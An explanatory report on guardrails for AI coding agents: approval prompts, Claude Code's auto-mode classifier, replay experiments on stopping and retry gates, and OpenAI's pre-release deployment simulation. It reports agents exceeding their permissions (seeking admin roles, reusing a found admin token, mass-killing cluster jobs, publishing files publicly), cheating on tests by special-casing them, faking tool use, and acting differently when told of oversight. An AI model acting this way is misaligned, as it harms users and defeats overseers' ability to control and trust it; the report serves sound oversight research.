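A later dispute over outages on Amazon's retail site adds little. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting had first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

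### How coding products set permissions

The simplest guardrail is to ask the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when the company introduced auto mode in early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default. Users approved 93% of these prompts by Anthropic's March 2026 count and 97% by its August count. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's study with paid testers offers better evidence of carelessness. The testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they push back when the question seems worth their attention.

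Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not clearly what it would do to the files. An attentive reviewer could easily have approved the comparison command that emptied the 22 tables.

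An allow-list lets chosen commands run without an approval prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI also let a user approve an action once or for a whole session. But a single allow-list entry can permit almost anything. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can carry out nearly any action an agent writes code for.

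An operating-system sandbox limits file and network access regardless of what a command is called. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. A sandbox also helps less when the job requires production access. If an engineer gives the agent access to the live database with a password that permits deletion, the sandbox's limits won't prevent a deletion.

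Products such as Codex combine these methods. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to approving each action is often an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control. Claude Code's auto mode is one such reviewer, although users can edit its lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, but still recommended that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

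### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check by the classifier. Version control makes those edits easy to review. The user's narrow allow rules still apply, but broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command, do not. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project unless a narrow rule already allows them.

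Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and the results its tools return. Removing the prose keeps the agent's arguments from influencing the classifier's decision. Removing the tool results keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page. With both removed, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier's input doesn't show whether a query returned that job's name or the agent made it up.

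The classifier then compares the action with more than twenty block rules and a short list of exceptions, and checks whether the user authorized it. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. The classifier is also supposed to judge an action by its effects rather than its wording, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier should take the script's contents into account.

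This design can make an instruction work almost like a permission limit. If Lemkin had typed his freeze into Claude Code with auto mode on, the classifier would have received the freeze together with any command to wipe the database. But the classifier makes mistakes, and the agent could still have edited code in the project folder because those edits skip the classifier.

It works in two stages. A fast filter, told to err toward blocking, gives a yes or no. If it flags the action, a slower stage reasons through the same material and decides. Anthropic's March 2026 post gives error rates for the filter alone and for the complete system:

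| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through about ten more of every hundred overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a related result from the AmPermBench benchmark, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

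The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. As graded by a model, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study. But users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap.

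A test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs better separates the model's effect from the guardrail's, because the testers ran agents with and without the guardrail. They used 72 scenarios of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the models provided nearly all the protection. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's automatic reviewer cut the success rate by about two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. The test covers hidden attacks, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent will delete things because it is too eager to help.

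### What the logs reveal

Auto mode is a retry gate. When it denies an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After repeated denials, a person takes over approvals. If Claude Code is running unattended, it ends the process instead, which makes auto mode a stopping gate.

A vendor can learn what its agents attempt from the actions it denies. Anthropic describes three denials that auto mode recorded inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative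 control. If the classifier had been off, a vendor might have learned of these attempts only from the damage. A log of human approvals would be less reliable, because tired users approve dangerous commands along with the rest.

The number of denials is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer's session transcripts contained a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. False alarms could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, then the chance of at least one denial in a session with 26 harmless actions is

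$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{26} \approx 0.10.$$

Someone has to read the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

A vendor that checks only the target system's log can also miss an agent's forbidden attempts. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with an enforced gate, using several coding agents and a mock target system. In one run, OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model, tried a forbidden operation with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused it seven times and logged each refusal, but none appeared in the mock system's log. The agent disclosed the attempts in its final message, but other agents may not.

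Some behavior never appears in a log of denials. Actions that skip the classifier get no verdict, and those it wrongly allows look like ordinary approvals. An agent may also avoid proposing an action because it has learned of the limit from its instructions, its tools, or an earlier refusal. Replit's agent now reads production through a copy it cannot alter, so it might never propose deleting a live table. Its log would look the same whether it was unwilling to delete the table or knew that it couldn't.

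A refusal also makes it harder to interpret an agent that stops asking for permission. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. An agent that stops asking after a denial may have accepted the limit, or it may have found a route that triggers no check. A vendor who wants to measure propensity would do better to look at the first forbidden proposal in each session, before the agent has learned from a refusal where the limits are.

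Ungated runs in a contained environment can provide some of the information missing from the logs. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents with a neutral instructions file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. When the gate was on, it denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. The study attributes the absence of crossings in the gated runs to the gate and the low number of attempts to the agents. That interpretation is sensible, but the numbers are small and the study's preset analysis reached no conclusion on any of its comparisons.

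## Predicting guarded behavior from unguarded logs: the AGENT-RISK experiments

An operator with logs of ungated runs can try to forecast what the same agent will do behind a gate. *AGENT-RISK* is the most direct test of such forecasts so far. Zhao and colleagues logged agents with no actions blocked, predicted how often the agents would do harm behind various gates, and then ran them behind those gates to check, recording about 49,000 runs in all. The logs were enough to judge whether a gate was acceptable when the gate ended the run. When the gate refused an action and let the agent continue, the researchers couldn't judge this from the logs alone and had to rerun the agents from saved points.

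### Replaying a log through a new gate

In these experiments, a small language model called the monitor scores each proposed action for risk before the action runs. During logging, the scores had no effect on the run. A gate adds a threshold to the monitor. At the first action that scores above the threshold, a stopping gate ends the run, while a retry gate only refuses the action.

To replay a run, the operator goes through the recorded scores in order and works out what the new gate would have done at each one. The replay ends at the first step where the new rule would have acted differently from the old one, because the record describes the gated agent only up to that point. A run "agrees" if the gate would never have acted, so its recorded outcome stands. It "stops" if a stopping gate would have ended it. It "continues" if a retry gate would have refused an action and left the agent in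 a situation that the log doesn't contain.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step run and made-up scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would first act at the third step. The log shows everything that happens before then. However, no recorded run ended in a stop, so the operator has to decide how to count one. The log may also not show whether the stop would have prevented any harm, since it would prevent damage done at the fourth step but not at the second. If the gate refuses the action instead of ending the run, the agent's next move follows a refusal, so the recorded fourth step no longer shows what the agent would do.

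For harm, their decomposition comes to

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{agree, harm}) + P(\text{stop, harm before the stop}) + P(\text{continue, harm}),$$

where the left side is the harm rate behind the new gate. The operator can count the agreeing and stopped runs in the log. The continuing runs need other evidence, such as similar recorded cases, new runs or worst-case bounds. (The simple harm formula, attempt rate times the share that gets through, is the special case in which nothing continues and nothing harmful comes before a stop.)

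The decomposition depends on three assumptions. Nothing except the gate may change, which rules out silent updates to a tool or to a model whose name stays the same. The agent must not anticipate the gate, so the operator can't mention it in the prompt. The operator also has to state how a stopped run is scored. These experiments scored it as a failed task, counting any harm done before the stop and adding none after it.

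The data can't confirm that last assumption, and it may be optimistic. A user whose agent stops halfway may finish the job by some riskier route. In one log of 1,000 runs, the gate would have stopped 372 before they did any harm. If each of those led to harm later with probability $p$, the predicted harm rate would rise from 0.039 to

$$0.039 + 0.372\,p,$$

which passes 10% once $p$ is above about 0.16.

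### Why a strict log can't settle a looser gate

A permissive log contains everything that a stricter stopping gate would have cut off, so the operator can apply the stricter gate afterwards by cutting the log short. A log recorded behind a strict gate can't be extended to show what would have happened behind a looser one. If the four-step run had taken place behind the 0.94 gate, for example, the log would end at the action that scored 0.97. A gate with a threshold of 0.98 would have run that action, but the log would contain neither its effect nor the fourth step.

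This is why Zhao and colleagues advise logging under the most permissive safe gate, though the word "safe" limits that advice a good deal. Few companies would let an ungated database agent work on live orders just to collect a log, so a truly permissive log will usually come from a sandbox. The assumption that nothing but the gate changes then holds only if the sandbox has the same data, tools and instructions as production. The experiments measure the effect of adding a gate but not the effect of moving from a sandbox to production, because the ungated logs and the gated live runs came from the same test environments.

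### Stopping gates and the timing of harm

Most runs used ControlArena, a set of test environments from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. The agent carried out command-line tasks in a fresh container. The rules forbade network access, attempts to gain higher privileges, and file changes or destructive commands outside two working folders. A fixed program checked each executed command, and any violation counted as harm. In a second environment, the agent handled airline bookings for simulated customers, and any booking change that broke the airline's written policy counted as harm. The agents were two open-weight Qwen models with 14 and 27 billion parameters.

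Replay predicted the effect of stopping gates well in all three main comparisons. With the smaller model on the command line, it predicted harm in 3.9% of runs, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live runs. With the larger model, the predicted rate was about 23% and the live rate was 22.5%. With the airline agent, the rates were 46.3% and 46.2%. The airline match is weaker evidence because the gate removed only about five percentage points of harm and the study's acceptable error was three points. Stopping gates are generally easy to predict because an agent that doesn't know about the gate behaves the same until the run ends, so a match mainly confirms that the logging and the replay work.

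A log that doesn't record when harm occurred supports a weaker guarantee. Using 300 runs with the harm recorded step by step, the researchers could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep harm to at most 6.4% of runs. When they hid the timing and kept only whether each run had done harm, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. They had to count every harmful run that the gate would have stopped as still harmful, because the damage might have come before the stop. In the log of 1,000 runs, hiding the timing raised the limit from 5.1% to 11.1%.

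More runs of the same kind would not fix this. Zhao and colleagues prove that a log is sufficient for replay exactly when any two runs that look the same in the log would also count the same under the new gate. The four-step runs with early and late damage look identical in a log without timing, but only the early damage still counts under the gate. The operator can sometimes recover the timing. In the airline environment, rerunning the checking program on the recorded tool calls restored it for all 1,200 runs. Recovering it would be much harder from an incident register that records only which runs ended with lost data.

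### After a refusal

Retry gates are harder to forecast because ungated runs don't show how the agent responds to a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no number of ungated runs can reveal this. The proof compares two hypothetical agents that each take two steps. Without a gate, both propose a violation at the first step with probability $q$ and always do something harmless at the second. After a block, the compliant agent still does something harmless, while the persistent agent proposes a new violation with probability $p$. Their ungated logs are indistinguishable, and the monitor gives every action the same score, so the scores can't distinguish the agents either.

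To prevent all harm, a gate must block the first step of every run. With the compliant agent it can then relax, but with the persistent agent it must block the second step too. The average number of harmless actions it blocks per run is therefore

$$1-q \quad \text{for the compliant agent,} \qquad (1-q)+(1-p) \quad \text{for the persistent one.}$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the two values are 0.9 and 1.4. An estimate that uses only ungated runs and scores must be the same for both agents, so it is wrong about at least one of them. An operator therefore can't tell from an ungated log whether an agent is persistent, though the result doesn't imply that real agents are persistent.

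Ray also ran a small agent on tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions, with and without a gate that dropped suspicious tool calls. In 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. When an attack succeeded only with the gate, blocking one action had apparently sent the agent down a path where a different attack worked. A replay that only deletes the blocked actions can't produce such cases, because it can only remove attacks. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since the same 389 tasks without a gate produced 45 successful attacks in one batch and 38 in another. Across the full set of tasks, the stricter gate blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%.

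An agent's next action depends partly on how the guardrail words its refusal. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small Qwen model that received a bare denial often repeated the same call, making about 1.9 attempts per refused action. When the refusal included feedback, it made 1.4. Across all the models in the study, agents given feedback later carried out 9.1% of refused actions properly, for instance by first getting the missing confirmation, compared with 5.5% without feedback.

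An agent's response to a refusal also depends on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents couldn't answer and had the search tool return a refusal instead of irrelevant passages. For three models, the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 24% to 84%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt had a larger effect on those two, raising the figure to 17.3%. These rates shouldn't be applied to forbidden actions, because a search tool that has no relevant results is different from a permission system. But they make it risky to assume that one model will respond to a refusal as another does.

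### Two retry gates and one log

Zhao and colleagues tested their workaround for this problem on 7,200 ungated command-line runs of the larger model. They evaluated two retry gates, a lenient one that would have refused at least one action in 14% of the runs and a strict one that would have done so in 41%. While recording the log, their software saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring action, without reference to either gate. For each run that a gate would have interrupted, they restored the copy from just before the first refusal, refused the action and let the agent continue with the gate on. This took 3,961 partial reruns. They fixed their predictions before reading the results of 7,200 live runs behind each gate.

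| Estimate of the harm rate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Ignoring the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Counting each refusal as a stop | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Deleting blocked actions and keeping the rest | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The strict gate shows where the range comes from. It would have left 4,271 runs alone, and 387 of those did harm. In 92 runs its first refusal would have come at the last step, when the agent had no moves left, and 23 of those had already done harm. That leaves 2,837 runs in which the agent would have carried on. If all of them ended in harm, the rate would be

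$$\frac{387 + 23 + 2837}{7200} \approx 45.1\%.$$

If none did harm after the refusal, the rate would be 10.0%, counting only the damage already done. The log is consistent with either extreme. In the reruns, 730 of the 2,837 ended in harm, which puts the rate at 15.8%.

These counts also imply that the strict gate's refusals prevented most of the harm. Among runs that had been harmless until the gate's first refusal, about two-thirds went on to do harm in the ungated log, compared with about one in six after a refusal. One in six is still far too many for an operator to treat a refusal as the end of the run.

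That mistake can reverse a decision. The researchers had declared in advance that they would approve a gate if harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, with 95% confidence in each. The live runs rejected the lenient gate and approved the strict one, and so did the log with the reruns. Counting refusals as stops puts the lenient gate's harm at 24.4%, just under the limit, so an operator who took that figure at face value would approve a gate that caused harm in 28.8% of live runs. The same operator would reject the strict gate, because every interrupted run would count as a failed task and the estimated success rate would be only 33.4%. (An operator who applied the confidence requirement would approve neither gate, which at least avoids the dangerous error.)

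Deleting the blocked actions and keeping the rest of each recorded run happened to give both correct decisions here. But this method overestimated harm by more than two percentage points for each gate, and it is unjustified in principle because the later recorded actions may depend on the deleted ones.

The reruns used about 15% as many model calls as the live runs of the two gates. That comparison overstates the reruns' advantage, because 7,200 live runs per gate were more than necessary. A live test just large enough to reach both decisions nine times out of ten would have taken about twice as many calls as the reruns. These figures exclude the calls needed to record the log. An operator who had to record it first would use fewer calls by testing the gates live, if a live test were acceptable.

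The method also worked with the smaller command-line model. From the log alone, the harm rate could have been anywhere from 2.3% to 42.2%. The reruns gave 2.9% and the live runs 3.0%. In the airline environment, the rerun and live figures were both about 50%. In all four comparisons, live harm was slightly higher than the reruns had predicted, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. These differences are small, but underestimating harm is the dangerous kind of error for someone approving a gate.

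One possible reason is that a restored sandbox doesn't exactly match the original. The researchers checked that its files matched and rebuilt the agent's conversation, but other parts of the machine's state could differ. Zhao and colleagues show that if restoration changes the probability of harm in continuing runs, the predicted harm rate shifts by at most that change times the share of runs that continue. About 39% of the runs continued under the strict gate, so a change of two percentage points would move the estimate by less than one point. Restoring a small sandbox is much easier than restoring production, where some effects can't be undone, such as a customer having read an email.

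Longer tasks make the log less informative. In a separate set of 600 runs with up to 40 steps, 77% of runs agreed with a retry gate at the first step and 57% agreed all the way through. The worst-case harm rate reached 47%. An agent that works longer has more chances to meet a refusal, and an operator has to rerun more of its behavior.

### Telling the agent about the gate

The agents in those tests were not told about the gate. To see whether telling them made a difference, the researchers ran each of 400 combinations of task and random seed with no gate, with an unannounced stopping gate, and with the same gate announced in the prompt. The unannounced gate stopped 153 of the 400 runs, close to the replay prediction. The announced gate stopped 181, a difference of seven percentage points (95% confidence interval about two to twelve).

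The direction of the change is odd, since one might expect an agent to be more careful when it knows about a gate. The experiment doesn't show why it wasn't. Any extra text in the prompt might have changed the agent's behavior, and the experiment didn't test an unrelated sentence of the same length. In each of the three conditions, including the one without a gate, 10 of the 400 runs did harm. The safest conclusion is that announcing a gate can make a forecast wrong, and the operator has to measure by how much and in which direction.

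In another experiment, announcing oversight made an agent behave much better. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so that any pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, each time by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. One added sentence was enough to change this:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
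|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

The model still solved the ordinary versions of the tasks about as often as before. The most effective sentence didn't mention watching, so a belief that someone was watching may not explain why the model behaved. The other sentences may have worked partly by reminding the model what the user would want. Ghosh also offered the model a command line that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded, and none of the four remaining cheats happened there. Four cases are too few to show that the model wouldn't take such an opportunity.

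Real products rarely hide their guardrails from the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the first denial reveals that something is checking the agent's actions. An ungated log with no mention of oversight is therefore a doubtful basis for predicting how such an agent will behave, even if the sandbox matches production in every other way.

### New models and inherited workspaces

Behavior is even harder to predict when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues took 99 logged runs of the smaller model and gave the larger one the same inputs and random seeds. The larger model reproduced none of the runs from start to finish, while the smaller one reproduced all 99. But the smaller model reproduced only 2 after a change to the low-level software that runs it, and only 1 after a change in numerical precision.

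Exact reproduction is a very demanding standard. Two models can word their commands differently and do equally little damage, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the new model is more dangerous, or even very different. But replay can only use runs that match, so the old log provided no estimate of the new model's harm rate, and the study didn't estimate it by other means. A developer who wants to know how a new model will behave has to run it, for example on recorded production conversations.

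The workspace an agent starts from also affects how often it breaks the rules. In a relay test, one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and then another took over the same workspace. The successor broke the rules in 11.5% of 1,600 relays. It did so in 17.8% of runs when given the same task in a clean sandbox, and in about 11.8% when started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace. The clean sandbox overstated the violation rate here, so evaluators can't assume that a simpler test environment will understate it.

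The two agents' failures were also correlated. Both broke the rules in 8.5% of relays, compared with about 2% if their failures had been independent. Some tasks were riskier than others for both agents. An operator who tests each agent alone and multiplies their failure rates would badly underestimate how often both fail on the same task.

All of these results come from two fairly small open-weight models, neither of which was trying to evade oversight. The method can't yet handle an agent that behaves differently when it suspects a gate than when it thinks nobody is checking. Such an agent would violate the no-anticipation assumption, and the ungated log would not reveal it. This matters most for larger models that are better at recognizing tests. The mathematics doesn't depend on model size, but the close match between reruns and live runs may not carry over to larger models.

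### Guardrails that look ahead

Some newer guardrails try to predict an action's consequences before allowing it, using a language model called a "world model". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *AGENT-RISK*, compared three arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and then act as it liked. In the third, a "retry gate" used the forecast to allow each eligible action or send it back for revision. The researchers tested four models as agents in simulated office work and household tasks.

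In office work, the gate raised the safety score of all four models. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the agent kept to its permitted tools, resources and flows of information. In household tasks, the share of runs that were confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model and fell for three:

| Model | Office safety score, without and with the gate | Safe household successes, without and with the gate |
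|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Some of the household declines are small enough to be noise, but the household results show no general benefit from the gate. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion score for office work also fell with the gate, from 85.7 to 77.3 out of 100. Compared with no forecasting, the gate used about six times as many tokens in office work and three times as many in household tasks. Optional forecasts did little. In office work, they lowered the safety scores of two models and raised those of two others. An operator with only the ungated scores could not have predicted which models the gate would help in which setting.

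Poor forecasts explain part of this. In a separate test of seven world models on recorded runs, several missed many more of the risky actions when forecasting beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy could still stay high because most actions were harmless, so a forecast of "no risk" was usually right.

Yet more accurate forecasts don't automatically make a better gate, and corrupting them can raise its safety score. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues replaced the explanation in each forecast with irrelevant text but kept its verdict, the Qwen model's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the forecasts, so that the gate favored risky actions over safe ones, the safety score rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a gated agent's safety score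 is nearly meaningless without its completion score.

A refusal can change the rest of a run. In one household run, the agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it. The agent then proposed pouring the water again, and this time the world model rated the risk below the threshold, although the strip was still on. The gate let the action through within two steps of refusing it, and the run failed its safety check, so it would be wrong to count the first refusal as a prevented accident.

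The researchers also replaced the forecasts with trials. They first ran each checked action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the gate the observed result, in effect using a permissive sandbox to test one action at a time. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4 with trials, but the scores of Qwen and GLM fell slightly, and all three still had violations. A trial shows what one action does in the current state, but not what the agent will choose to do next.

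## Predicting deployment from production conversations: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it in situations that an older model met, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The new model chooses its own actions, because replaying the old model's actions wouldn't show what the new one would do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with what models did after release. For GPT-5.4, 15 of 20 forecasts fell within a factor of two of the real rate. The worst was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation differed from production.

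### From recorded conversation to forecast

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the current model. They pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, a portion they call the prefix. The candidate model awaiting release then writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble production. For example, if a user planned a trip with GPT-5.2 and asked in a third message whether a museum opens on Mondays, GPT-5.4 would receive the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's two earlier replies, and answer the museum question.

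An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that the researchers weren't already tracking. They add what it finds to their list, settle on a grading prompt for each category, and use the share of replies that fall into each category as the forecast. After the release, they apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

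For any one kind of misbehavior, the forecast and the outcome are both averages over prefixes:

$$\text{forecast} = \sum_h D_{\text{old}}(h)\,\hat{P}(h), \qquad \text{outcome} = \sum_h D_{\text{new}}(h)\,P(h).$$

Here $D(h)$ is how often the prefix $h$ appears in conversations with the old or the new model. $P(h)$ is the probability that the new model misbehaves after that prefix in production, and $\hat{P}(h)$ is the same probability in the simulation. Apart from sampling noise, the forecast is exact if users have the same conversations with the new model and the model behaves the same in simulation and production.

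Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The study included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, employees, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat much better than agents at work. A GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each conversation against 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

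### How the forecasts did

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test because the researchers fixed them before seeing the outcomes, whereas the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Not all of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the model's release, however. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

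OpenAI's usual tests rely on "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Among the content categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where those prompts had drawn no unsafe reply from any of the models and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism makes the simulation's lead much narrower, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all four correctly while the challenging prompts predicted two.

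The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts. A high correlation is easier to get here because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, and misbehavior that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's old rates.

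Williams and colleagues' first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They scored each forecast by how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). An error in copying one of GPT-5.2's rates had earlier made the simulation look better, but even then the result was not significant (p = 0.20). The simulation did beat the challenging prompts on this score (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmed.

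OpenAI attributes the failure partly to how little the rates changed. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the old rate did in only three of the nine categories that moved by less than 1.5 times, but in eight of the other eleven. Developers care most about those eleven, but nobody can identify them before the release, and they are by definition the categories where assuming no change works badly. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning of large changes than as a general replacement for the old rates.

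Some of the simulation's error is a consistent bias. It estimated harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. For the GPT-5.6 system card (a safety report published with the model), OpenAI therefore compared simulations of the new and old models, so that a shared bias would largely cancel. The comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, which OpenAI judged still low enough for release. For harassment, the same approach would have predicted almost no change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, close to the small rise that occurred.

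### An error that measures parity

The forecast that was off by a factor of 21 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate more than tripled to 35.2.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation a second time, now on prefixes from its own production conversations. If the simulation were perfect, this run would reproduce GPT-5.4's real rates, because the model and the conversations are the same. Any gap beyond chance is environment error. The gap between the two simulated runs, which differ only in whose conversations they use, is prefix error. The two multiply to give the whole error:

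$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{5.4 on 5.2's prefixes}}{\text{5.4 on its own prefixes}} \times \frac{\text{5.4 on its own prefixes}}{\text{real rate}}.$$

Environment error was the main source of the largest misses. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone accounts for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking forecast.

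The researchers suspect that most of this came from generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search returns different pages from one week to the next. The worst forecast, unsurprisingly, concerned misuse of a tool, though Williams and colleagues don't identify the cause of that error.

Prefix error was smaller, probably because people asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. Even very old conversations were somewhat useful. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Outside evaluators, who can't see OpenAI's logs, can therefore use a rough version of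 the method for chat, but this version hasn't been validated for agents.

Rates also drift while a model is in service. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI updates its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during a deployment, so the drift may come from those updates as well as from users. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations may be better.

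The dev/prod parity rule calls for removing differences between environments, and the second GPT-5.4 run measures how much the remaining differences affect the behavior being studied. Anyone with a sandbox and a production log could make the same measurement for an agent already in service, by running it on recorded tasks in the sandbox and comparing how often the behavior occurs there and in production. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the sandbox's results for the next model. A small gap would be a weaker reason to trust them, since the new model may use tools that the old one rarely used, and the sandbox may simulate those tools inaccurately.

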